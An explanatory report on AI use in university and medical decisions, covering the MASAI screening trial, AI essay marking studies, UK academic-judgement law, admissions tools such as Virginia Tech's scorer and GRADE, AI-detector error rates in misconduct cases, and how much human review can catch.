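Screening with fewer readers could still have missed other cancers. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met their aim of showing that the rate with AI was at most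 20% higher than the standard rate.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Some of the extra cancers detected with AI might never have caused harm, and Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

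MASAI is good evidence that AI can help direct human attention, but it does not show which part of the procedure was responsible for the results. The AI's marks may have led to the extra cancers being detected, while the sorting reduced the workload. A system can also change after a trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of the same software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, against 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The newer version was no better at identifying interval cancers.

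Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, was closer to parallel review. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see the AI's result, and a scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that one radiologist plus the AI performed as well as two radiologists. Separate judgements can therefore work well in medicine too, although the study did not compare them directly with the MASAI procedure.

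A university could copy MASAI by giving every resit request one reader and the risky ones a second reader, but it could not assume similar results. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only they could read scans alone. A university may also never hear from a student it wrongly refused, whereas doctors eventually learn about many missed cancers because the patients become ill.

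### Two records of one case

The record of a review should make it possible to see how the reviewer reached the decision. Here is an adequate record for the resit request:

In one example of a review, a student who missed an exam asks for a new sitting. The reviewer reads her request and hospital discharge letter, then saves a first view at 10.12, before opening the AI's output. That first view is to grant the request. The letter is dated Thursday and mentions a four-day stay, so the student was in hospital on Tuesday, the day of the exam. Her request is three working days late, but she was in hospital and says she was too ill to write sooner. The AI recommends refusal. It scores the evidence 2 out of 10 and gives as reasons that the request is late and the letter does not cover the exam. The reviewer records that the AI's draft ignores the length of the stay and the exception for late requests.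 The reviewer also adds that the student's mother emailed on the morning of the exam to say her daughter was in hospital, which the AI could not have found because it cannot search that mailbox. The reviewer grants a new sitting and tells the student that her letter shows she was in hospital on the day of the exam and that her explanation for the delay is accepted.

The reviewer could write this in a few minutes, and a colleague could check every claim in it against the letter, the rules and the mailbox. This is an empty record of the same case:

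> I have carefully reviewed the AI's output and all supporting documents, and have considered the student's individual circumstances in full. I agree with the recommendation. Decision: refused. Reasons: request late, evidence insufficient.

This record mentions all the right activities, but it would fit any late request with a document attached. It contains no date, so neither the student nor an appeals officer can see where the reviewer went wrong. Asking for more detail would not be enough, because an AI can write a long and specific record in seconds. The reviewer's first view is harder to fake if the software saves it before showing the AI's output, although a determined reviewer could still paste the letter into another chatbot.

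## Can a university let AI mark students' work?

A reviewer can check the resit refusal against a hospital letter, but no document shows what mark an essay deserves. Researchers therefore have to judge AI marking by comparing it with marking by people, who also make mistakes.

### How AI marks compare with human ones

The largest of three recent studies is OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team published in May 2026. Psychology students at three British universities volunteered 761 essays from their coursework and exams. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the essays. They tried many versions of the instructions, from a single sentence to a full marking scheme with the usual spread of marks, and kept the ones that worked best. They then combined the three models' marks and compared the result with the marks the universities had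 awarded.

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

British universities group marks into classes, with a first starting at 70, an upper second at 60 and a lower second at 50. How often the AI picks the right class can be misleading, because if 60% of essays deserve an upper second, software that gives every essay 65 will be right 60% of the time. Weighted kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if the agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect, and a disagreement that is twice as large counts four times as much. At Cambridge, the AI agreed with the human markers about as well as two human markers would be expected to agree with each other, but it did worse at the other two universities.

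The AI's marks also bunched in the middle. Essays that people had marked at 75 got several points less from every model, and essays marked at 50 got several points more. Part of this gap would appear even if the AI were right. An essay with a 75 is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so a second person would probably also give it slightly less on average. OpRaise treats the human marks as correct, so its figures don't show how much of the gap is a real fault in the AI. The bunching still matters to a university because students near the top could lose a first, and students near the bottom could pass with work that a lecturer would fail.

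The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. These effects were mostly small, but the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Deborah Talmi, who led the project, said in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) that relying heavily on current AI would favour style over substance.

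A smaller study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays also found that AI gave weak essays higher marks than humans did and strong essays lower ones. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), the researchers gave the essays to two unnamed versions of ChatGPT with four different sets of instructions. One AI mark differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100. The overall marks were fairly close on average, but the marks for the seven individual criteria were much further apart. A student could therefore get a reasonable total and still receive bad advice about what to improve.

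Both studies used human marks as the standard, but researchers in Passau, Germany, did not assume that the human marker was right. They measured how closely human markers agreed on 300 answers to macroeconomics exam questions, then replaced one marker with GPT-4 (University of Passau, *Passau study shows*, 2025). If agreement rose, they took this as a sign that GPT-4 had done better than the person it replaced.

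GPT-4 ranked answers about as well as the human markers did. It was slightly worse at awarding points, and was sometimes too generous by almost a whole grade. Unlike the models in the Cambridge-led study, it showed no significant preference for longer answers, perhaps because macroeconomics exam questions leave less room for style than psychology essays do.

The Passau method is a clever way to deal with the lack of a right answer, but it works only if the markers do not share the same faults. If GPT-4 and the human markers all reward answers that sound confident, they will agree more without marking any better.

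GPT-4 was already an old model when the Passau study came out. The Cambridge-led team used the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT available in April 2026, but AI companies have since released stronger models, so none of these three studies shows how well the best current AI marks. The differences between universities are a more lasting reason for caution, because a model that does well on one department's essays may do badly on another's. OpRaise recommends that each university test the exact system it plans to use on its own students' work.

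### Academic judgement

Even if AI marks were good enough, a university in England or Wales would have a legal reason to hesitate, because a student who thinks a mark is too low usually cannot get an outside body to change it. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator from reviewing any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement, and the courts also refuse to decide what mark a student deserved.

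The OIA's guidance, *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, limits the exemption for academic judgement to matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". Marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally qualify, but the facts of a case, the fairness of a procedure and evidence of bias do not. A student with a 58 therefore can't ask the OIA to decide that her essay deserved a 64, but she can complain that the second marker never read it.

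The High Court considered the limits of the exemption in *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education* (2013), a case about plagiarism. Mr Justice Males treated the choice of a mark as the standard example of academic judgement, but added that "there must still be an exercise of judgment". For instance, if software shows that a student has copied an entire article without acknowledgement, nobody needs to exercise judgement to find plagiarism.

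Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that universities could lose this protection if lecturers merely sign off an AI's marks. The protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Students can dispute whether anyone formed a view, though not the view itself. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, so the OIA can look into it.

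Dickinson doubts that sign-off solves the problem, because a proposed mark becomes the default and disagreeing with it takes work. Evidence for this comes from the Greek teachers, who corrected only about half of the error in a wrong mark. He also points out that AI marking saves time only if the lecturer skips most of the thinking, and then the mark is no longer based on the lecturer's own judgement.

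The OIA's exemption seems not to cover marks produced by software, because it is justified by the need for an expert's opinion and no expert gave one. A university could argue that the OIA's definition depends on what the judgement is about, not on who made it, so students still couldn't complain about a mark because marks are a matter for experts. But a university that defends its AI by saying that it marks as well as any lecturer will find it harder to claim that a lecturer's opinion was essential.

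The closest published case supports part of Dickinson's argument. In the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful, and said a detection tool had shown that AI wrote some of the feedback. The university denied using AI. The OIA accepted that the university could trust the marker's account of the marking over the detection tool, since such tools can be unreliable. It rejected the complaint about the feedback's quality as a challenge to academic judgement.

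So the OIA treated the use of AI as a fact it could examine. But the case does not show that a university loses its protection by signing off AI marks, because the OIA did not find that the marker had used AI. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. A lecturer who had only approved an AI's marks could not honestly give the same account as this marker. A software log of the lecturer confirming forty marks in twenty minutes would also give the student much better evidence than a detection tool can.

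If the university lost the protection, the OIA would probably tell it to have a person mark the essay, rather than choosing a new mark itself. That is a modest remedy for one student, but an expensive one if the university has marked a whole year group the same way.

The OIA may soon adopt wording that favours Dickinson's view. Dickinson reports in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA's drive for simplicity* that the OIA's draft new rules describe academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. The consultation has closed, and the final proposals are due to go to the OIA's board later in the year (OIA, *Scheme Consultation*, 2026).

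The exemption can be hard to justify for human marking too. In Wonkhe's *Academic judgement now that's magic*, Dickinson recalls academics complaining about workload models that allowed 15 minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay. He imagined a judge telling such a university that it should have taken more care. A lecturer who spends those 15 minutes reading the essay has still formed a judgement of it, though perhaps a poor one.

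### What the rules allow

The clearest rule on AI marking is Ofqual's bar on AI as the sole marker, which covers only the school and vocational qualifications Ofqual regulates, not university degrees. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements about a student's attainment. The rule also applies when a school or college does the marking. Because the rule depends on this definition, better AI would not be enough to satisfy it. Williamson notes that concerns about bias, inaccuracy and transparency are also behind the policy.

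Ofqual (2024) set out this policy in a paper it updated in July 2026. Ofqual said at the time that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children (*Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

Universities write their own rules, and these differ on whether AI may suggest a mark. The London School of Economics (LSE) adopted some of the more detailed rules for a pilot in 2025/26. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) bars staff from letting AI produce marks or feedback with little or no human involvement, except in established uses such as multiple-choice tests. Staff may use AI to help write feedback if they tell students, but they must not upload students' work without explicit permission. The pilot does not cover dissertations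 on taught courses.

One of the LSE's examples is a lecturer with more than 100 essays to mark in two weeks. The lecturer reads each essay, notes which criteria the student met and roughly how well, and gives an AI those notes, but not the essay or the student's name. The AI drafts the feedback, and the lecturer checks and personalises it.

This order protects the lecturer's judgement because the AI comes in only after the lecturer has assessed the essay. The LSE therefore says it will not accept challenges to academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback appropriately. That position looks much safer than refusing challenges to an AI's marks. But the AI has never seen the essay, so if the notes are thin, its feedback will either be vague or contain made-up details. The rules also don't define the "specific circumstances" in which staff need not do the primary reading.

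The University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks and grades in summative assessment, which counts towards a student's result. It permits approved AI in feedback and in formative assessment, which is meant to help students learn. The University of Melbourne is more permissive. According to Internet Policy Review, it lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work as long as they review the output and remain responsible for academic judgement.

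Sydney's rule is easier to enforce, because a university can more easily check whether a tool produces marks than whether a lecturer thought about them. Melbourne's rule would let a careful lecturer use an AI's assessment well, but how well it protects students depends entirely on how well the lecturer reviews that assessment.

Queen Mary University of London's *AI for marking* recommends ordinary automated marking for quizzes, coding tests and numerical problems, where fixed rules can determine whether an answer is correct. For essays and reports, AI may draft feedback but should not be the final marker. Dividing the work this way is sensible, although some short written answers will fall between the two groups.

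Daka's *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (2026) reported that Imperial College London appeared to have no firm guidance on how far lecturers could use AI in assessment, and that practice varied between departments. Meanwhile, AI marking tools are spreading. Jisc, which supports British universities with digital technology, describes a marking and feedback tool from London South Bank University in *EduMark AI* (2025) and mentions pilots of three others.

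### The case for AI marking

Lecturers get tired, mark more harshly on some days than others, and disagree with their colleagues. A student who gets a strict marker may lose several points for reasons unrelated to the essay. By contrast, when OpRaise had the models mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

In *AI no substitute for human judgement?* (2026), Prince Sarpong, who teaches financial planning in South Africa, argues for having AI draft critiques of students' work, which the academic then reviews and refines. Sarpong accepts that this might not save many hours, but expects it to improve quality and consistency because nobody can stay equally rigorous through a long pile of scripts.

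Some universities say that students are entitled to a human marker. The University of Leicester argues that an implicit teaching contract guarantees assessment by "trained, human experts", according to Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*. The article calls such commitments hypocritical after decades of disputes over staff pay and working conditions. That is a fair criticism of universities that promise careful human marking but don't pay for the time it takes, although it does not show that AI would mark better.

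The case for using AI is strongest for feedback on practice work. A lecturer with 100 essays may take weeks to return a few comments, whereas an AI can comment on a draft while the student still has time to change it. A mistake also does less harm when no mark depends on it. In the Cambridge-led study, the AI's feedback was three to eight times as long as the lecturers', which not every student would welcome. When the researchers made the lengths similar, staff and students found it hard to tell the AI's feedback from the lecturers'.

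Students also want a person to read their work. Some in OpRaise's focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked it. Marking also shows lecturers what their students have not understood, as a teacher quoted by Rowsell in *Academics risk 'losing craft of feedback' if outsourced to AI* points out, and lecturers lose this if AI does the marking. The LSE's approach keeps this benefit because lecturers still read the essays.

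### Why a consistent error can be worse

Consistency is valuable only if the marks are right. Suppose a student's degree depends on 24 essays of equal weight, and her work deserves an average of 71, a first. Human markers are typically off by six points on each essay, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If these errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the typical error in her average is 6/√24, or about 1.2 points.

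Now suppose an AI takes three points off every essay she writes because she uses short sentences and plain vocabulary. Each mark is closer to the right one than a human mark would typically be, but the errors never cancel out. Her average is 68, and she gets an upper second. So does every other student who deserves a 71 and writes the same way, which could include many studying in a second language.

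OpRaise warns that some groups could be affected more than others and tells universities to check that they meet their duties under the UK's Equality Act. Williamson cites studies in which AI marking performed differently across demographic groups. Using several models may not help much, because in the Cambridge-led study the models agreed with one another more than with the human markers, and combining them did not stop the marks from bunching in the middle.

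Human errors don't all cancel out either. If most lecturers in a department favour polished English, a student whose English is less polished will lose marks on essay after essay. An AI's error may be easier to find, because a university can run the same essays through it repeatedly and compare the results for different groups of students. But the university has to do this before the marks count, or it may assume the marks are fair because they are consistent.

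### Approval after an update

A tool that a university has tested and approved for feedback may later change. In Poudyal's example, an update adds proposed grades. The lecturer, who used to decide that an essay was worth 62, now accepts a 62 from the software. The student's record looks the same, but the university's claim to academic judgement is much weaker.

In Internet Policy Review, Poudyal argues that a tool approved for feedback needs renewed approval before it is used for grading. Feedback helps students learn, whereas grades record what they have achieved and often determine whether they can continue. A university that approved a tool for feedback has not considered whether it is suitable for grading, and a supplier's evidence that the new version performs better does not establish that it is.

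Poudyal would require a review when an update moves a tool from feedback to grading, changes its role in misconduct decisions, or delays human intervention until after the first results are out. The academic officials responsible for assessment would make the decision. Technical and purchasing staff would supply evidence about what had changed, and students could help identify possible harms.

The EU AI Act already contains a similar idea. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system that has passed one, except for certain changes planned and documented in advance. Poudyal wants universities to apply the same logic in their procedures, even where the law does not require it.

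Software changes constantly, and a committee cannot meet for every update. Limiting full reviews to changes in a tool's purpose or in human oversight solves most of this problem. But a supplier can replace the underlying model without changing the tool's purpose, and the new model may mark differently. OpRaise says that its results are accurate only for the models it tested.

To check those updates, a university could keep a set of essays that several lecturers have already marked and run them through each new version before staff use it. If essays that used to get 61 now get 66, or if the marks of one group of students fall, the university should send the tool back for approval, even if its interface hasn't changed.

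## How far can AI decide admissions and misconduct cases?

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, has an AI score application essays alongside a person, and has described the process in unusual detail. Applicants write four short answers, each of at most 120 words. Two people used to score every answer on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores were more than four points apart. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) set out a new process for students applying from August 2025:

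1. A member of the admissions team reads the answer and scores it.
2. The AI scores the same answer.
3. If the scores are no more than two points apart, no second person reads it.
4. If they are further apart, a second person does.
5. Admissions staff decide on the whole application.

The AI consists of three language models that vote on the essay score, Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Forbes in an interview republished by COWC. Neither the human reader nor the AI sees the applicant's name. The admissions decision depends mainly on grades and course difficulty, and choice of subject also weighs heavily, so a low essay score alone doesn't get anyone rejected.

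This is parallel review, provided that the reader doesn't see the AI's score first. The narrower margin helps because a second person now reads an answer that gets a 9 and a 6, which wouldn't have happened under the old rules.

Espinoza said the team chose the three-model vote partly because it disagreed least with human readers. But a second person comes in only when the scores disagree, so any fault the AI shares with the readers will go unnoticed.

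*After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reported that Espinoza expected the change to save at least 8,000 hours and to bring decisions forward by a month, to late January. The estimate of hours is about right, since one reader spending two minutes on each of four answers from the previous year's 57,622 applicants would need roughly 7,700 hours. If the scores were too far apart on a tenth of the answers, the extra readings would reduce the saving by nearly 770 hours.

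The university also promised research papers and openness about the results. Espinoza and Pacheco (2026) presented the process as a case study in *Admissions in the Age of AI*, at a conference in April. In October, Virginia Tech reported a record 58,052 applications and a first-year class of 7,495. It doesn't seem to have published how often the AI and the reader disagreed, whose score the second person usually supported, or whether the AI scored some groups of applicants lower. Another university would need those figures before copying the process.

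### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin gave a much simpler system a larger role. From 2013 its doctoral admissions committee used GRADE, a statistical model trained on 1,467 earlier applications to predict whether the committee would admit someone. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), who built the system, describe in *GRADE* how it worked in its first full season. Reviewers saw a predicted score from 0 to 5 for each applicant, with the two strongest and two weakest features of the file.

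GRADE's score also determined how closely reviewers had to read each application. Of 588 applications, GRADE put 27 in a top band, 148 in the middle and 413 at the bottom. Only the middle band required a full review. For the rest, a reviewer did a quick "check", looking for things the model could not take into account, such as publications, awards and who had written the references. Reviewers who agreed with GRADE's score did not have to enter their own, but those who disagreed had to do a full review, which took about five times as long.

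So a person looked at every file, unlike in the scholarship example. But Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that seeing the algorithm's output would "inevitably bias" a reviewer.

Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that GRADE cut reviewing time from 549 hours to 145, a saving of 74%. That figure leaves out 150 full reviews by committee members who ignored the instruction to do only a check. At 20 minutes each, these would bring the total to about 195 hours and the saving down to 64%. The saving is still large, but some committee members evidently thought a check was not enough.

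The evidence on accuracy is weaker. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly, but a program that rejected everybody would have scored 84.4%. GRADE did better at finding clear rejections, and could pick out about half of the rejected applicants with almost no errors. But an "error" meant a disagreement with a committee that could see GRADE's scores, so if a low score persuaded a reviewer to reject a good applicant, that counted as a correct prediction.

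GRADE's critics were more concerned about bias. The model learned from past decisions, so it would repeat any prejudices the committee had. It sorted applicants' universities into "elite", "good" and "other", and scored references higher for words such as "best" and "research". It did not use the applicant's own statement, because including it had not improved the predictions. But applicants can use that statement to explain a poor year or an unusual route into the subject.

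The model's creators replied that it gave zero weight to applicants' gender and ethnicity when they included both, and they took this as evidence that the committee had been neutral. This is poor evidence, because their method pushes a feature's weight to zero unless the feature clearly improves the prediction, and only 58 of the model's 427 features received any weight. A model can also disadvantage women without using gender, for example by undervaluing women's colleges. Comparing scores and outcomes across groups would have been a better test, but a researcher who studies biased algorithms told Inside Higher Ed that there seemed to have been no such audit.

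The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard, and announced this in December after criticism on Twitter. In its tweet, preserved in the AI Incident Database, the department cited the potential for bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the system had become too difficult to maintain. Both explanations may be true, but neither establishes whether GRADE treated applicants fairly during those seven years.

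### Other admissions offices

Few American colleges used AI to score or analyse applicants' written materials by the summer of 2025. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that 1% of colleges scored these materials automatically and 3% used AI to analyse them, while 16% were considering automatic scoring. About 270 colleges answered these questions, so 1% is about three colleges. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* reported that admissions departments across the country were turning to AI to help with essays and transcripts.

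Purdue University tried AI scoring on a smaller scale, for a summer research programme. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, had three OpenAI models score about 1,200 statements of purpose on six criteria and give reasons with short excerpts from each statement. The excerpts make the reasons easier to check. But the models disagreed more about the weaker statements, so a programme that used one model's scores to discard the bottom half would be relying on those scores where they depend most on the choice of model.

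Gecker describes other universities where AI prepares material for people to judge. Georgia Tech uses it to read transfer students' transcripts, which staff used to enter by hand. This seems a good use, because anyone can compare the result with the transcript, and a student is likely to notice a missing course. At the California Institute of Technology, a chatbot interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted, and academics review the recording. Stony Brook University has tested AI summaries of essays and references that would point out, for example, that an applicant had been ill or had cared for siblings. Such summaries could help a hurried reader, provided they don't omit details like these.

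Applicants do not always know that AI is used to evaluate their applications. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill faced complaints after its student newspaper reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and style of essays. The university then updated its website, which says that AI provides "data points" and that trained people evaluate every application.

Secrecy is a bigger problem when an admissions office uses AI to look for cheating. *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026) calls for admissions offices to be open about their AI-detection policies. Anderson teaches writing to applicants from low-income families and those who are the first in their family to go to university. An applicant whom an office quietly marks down on suspicion has no chance to reply, while an enrolled student usually gets a hearing, though it may be of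 little use.

### What a detector's score is evidence of

An AI detector estimates how much of a text resembles the output of a language model. A score of 84% means the software attributes 84% of the text to AI, not that there is an 84% chance that the student cheated.

Even a correct AI-detection score does not establish a breach, because students may have had permission to use AI. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, cites figures from Turnitin, whose detector many universities use. Of the Australian work it processed between October 2025 and April 2026, 53.6% contained some AI use and 10% was more than 80% AI-written. The detector can't separate students who broke the rules from those who did what their lecturer had asked, because it has no information about what each assignment allowed.

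Nor is it obvious how many flagged students are innocent, even when the detector rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a university checks 10,000 submissions with a detector that flags 80% of those that break the rules and 1% of honest ones. The result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| | 10% break the rules | 2% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions that break the rules | 1,000 | 200 |
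| Of these, flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Honest submissions | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 890 | 258 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 10% | 38% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but when fewer students cheat, it flags fewer guilty students and slightly more innocent ones, so a flag is much weaker evidence of cheating. A supplier's advertised 1% error rate is the share of honest submissions that are wrongly flagged. A misconduct panel sees only flagged submissions, and 38% of those may be honest. The university usually doesn't know which column applies to it, because it can't count the cheating it hasn't detected.

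The error rate may also be higher for some students. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half. Both the detectors and the chatbots have changed since, so this result doesn't show how often current tools go wrong. But in July 2025 the OIA still told universities to consider whether their tools might be biased against disabled students or those whose first language is not English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025).

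Even a small difference in error rates between groups of students matters. If a detector wrongly flagged 4% of honest essays by students writing in a second language, and caught 80% of the 2% that broke the rules, 71% of the essays it flagged would be honest. A university could measure how often its tool wrongly flags each group by running it on essays that students submitted before chatbots became available.

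### The Australian Catholic University cases

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). ACU called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

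These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the referrals involved AI, the other 10% could account for half of the confirmed breaches only if ACU confirmed no more than 20% of all referrals. ACU says it dismissed only a quarter, so either the 90% figure is too high or a great many cases ended in some other way. Nobody outside the university knows how many of the accused students were innocent. The number of dismissals does not show this either, because a panel can clear a guilty student for lack of evidence.

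The individual cases are clearer. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, was applying for jobs when ACU accused her. ACU took six months to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate position. Another student, training as a paramedic, supplied dozens of pages of evidence. The university's case rested on a Turnitin report that attributed 84% of the student's essay to AI. When the student asked for further evidence, ACU sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

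ACU said that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but Bergin reports that emails and other documents indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Turnitin warns on its website against using the report as the sole basis for action against a student. Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, which in effect required them to prove their innocence. ACU says it has ended this practice.

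ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it. It admitted that investigations had not always been timely and said it regretted the effect on some students. Delay itself does serious harm, because an accused student can lose a job or sleep badly for a term even if the panel clears her. University of Technology Sydney's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a large survey on the emotional effects of formal investigations. A lecturer could avoid some of this harm by asking to see a student's drafts before anyone opens a formal case.

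### What a misconduct panel has to add

Suppose three academics must decide whether a flagged student broke the rules, and their only evidence is the detector's report. In the 2% example, the chance that she did is 62% before they meet. It is still 62% if all three vote against her, because their votes add no independent evidence. A second detector may also add little, since both programs could be flagging the same plain, predictable sentences.

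A hearing can have just as little substance. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a student whose hearing lasted about five minutes. The panel asked one question: could the student think of a reason why the writing had been flagged as AI-generated? An innocent student has no way of knowing the answer. The panel also said the detection technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

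Drafts are much more useful. Suppose that 70% of innocent students can produce a convincing series of drafts, and so can 10% of guilty ones, some of whom fake them. Of the 258 flagged students, about 69 innocent and 16 guilty ones would have drafts, so a student who produces them is innocent about four times out of five. Among those with no drafts, 29 would be innocent and 144 guilty. Missing drafts count against a student, but a panel that treated them as proof would punish the 29 innocent students too.

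Cases from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) show how much else a panel may have to weigh. The OIA's *Casework note* says that it has received few complaints about AI so far, almost all from students who went through a misconduct procedure. In July 2025 the OIA published six case summaries, five of them about misconduct. Times Higher Education reported that the OIA had criticised universities for relying too heavily on detection software.

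In one OIA case, Turnitin had flagged a postgraduate's essay, which also cited works that did not exist. Invented references are better evidence than a Turnitin score, because anyone can check whether the works exist. But the student said they had recorded the references wrongly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university upheld the allegation and failed the student on the module. A panel given this explanation has to open the sources and check that they support what the essay says, because a wrongly recorded reference can usually be traced to a real article on the same point, while an invented one often can't be traced to any work.

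Many universities instead question the student in a viva, an oral examination on the work. This can settle the matter, as when a student told the examiners that AI had helped to write the dissertation, which the student had not declared on the submission form. The OIA found that student's complaint not justified. But an innocent student can also do badly in a viva. The OIA upheld a complaint from an international student who had received a mark of zero after a viva prompted by Turnitin. The student said that the long gap since submission had affected their recall, and that they had thought they could use Grammarly, a writing assistant, because English was not their first language.

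A panel cannot use a detector to determine whether the viva in that case was a fair test of authorship so long afterwards, or whether the rules made clear that Grammarly was forbidden. The panel also has to consider each allegation separately. In another case, which the OIA found partly justified, a panel read the transcript of a viva and found the student guilty both of using AI without acknowledgement and of colluding with another person. A poor answer about a paragraph might suggest that the student did not write it, but it does not show whether a chatbot or another person did.

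Some students cannot take part in a hearing. In another OIA case, an autistic student with anxiety and depression, who had recently been bereaved, told the university that they could not attend the panel. The panel considered the student's written evidence, compared the essay with examples of their other work, and decided that they had committed misconduct. Such a comparison doesn't depend on the detector, but it needs care because students write differently in an exam and at home, and some improve. A panel could put its questions in writing so that a student who can't attend can still explain the differences.

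The panel then has to apply the standard of proof. British universities generally use the balance of probabilities, which means that the university must show that a breach is more likely than not. The panel has to judge this on the evidence about the individual student. The detector's flag is not enough on its own, even though 62% of the flagged students in the 2% example had cheated. That figure describes the whole group and depends on a guess about how common cheating is. It would be the same for a student with two months of drafts and for one who cannot explain her own title. A university that treated the flag as proof would punish all 258 flagged students, including 98 who had done nothing wrong.

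Finally, it has to give reasons that she can contest. "Turnitin indicated 84% AI content" gives her nothing to answer, because she can't inspect how the software reached that figure. A panel might instead write that the assignment prohibited AI, that three of her sources do not exist, that she could not explain her main argument ten days after submitting it, and that the file's history shows 1,800 words were pasted in at once. She might reply to the last point that she wrote the essay in another program and copied it across. If she still has the original file, an appeal panel can check it.

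## How many outputs can people properly review?

Careful review uses a lot of staff time. If three academics spent an hour on each of the 258 flagged students in the misconduct example, the hearings alone would take 774 hours. A university can work out the cost of reviewing any AI's outputs with a simple sum:

review hours = number of outputs × minutes per output ÷ 60

What it gets in return depends on how many errors remain afterwards:

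errors left = the AI's errors × (1 − catch rate) + good outputs that reviewers wrongly change

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an AI drafts decisions on 4,000 student requests a year and gets 200 of them seriously wrong. Staff have 200 hours to review them, which is three minutes per request. They could instead spend twelve minutes on each of 1,000 requests and leave the rest unread. Leaving aside good outputs that they wrongly change, the results might look like this:

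| Use of the 200 hours | Errors among the requests reviewed | Catch rate | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes on all 4,000 | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 12 minutes on the riskiest 1,000 | 140 | 80% | 112 | 88 |
| 12 minutes on a random 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 | 160 |

Staff who read a quarter of the requests properly can find almost twice as many errors as they would by skimming them all, but only if the university knows roughly where the errors are. The middle row assumes that the riskiest quarter contains 70% of the errors. If it contained 37.5%, or 75 errors, staff would find 60 of them, the same number as by skimming everything. They would find fewer if they read a random quarter.

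Staff reading the riskiest 1,000 requests would catch as many errors as the skimmers even if their catch rate were 43% rather than 80%. But at 80%, 88 errors would remain, 60 of them in requests that nobody had opened, so those students would need some other protection.

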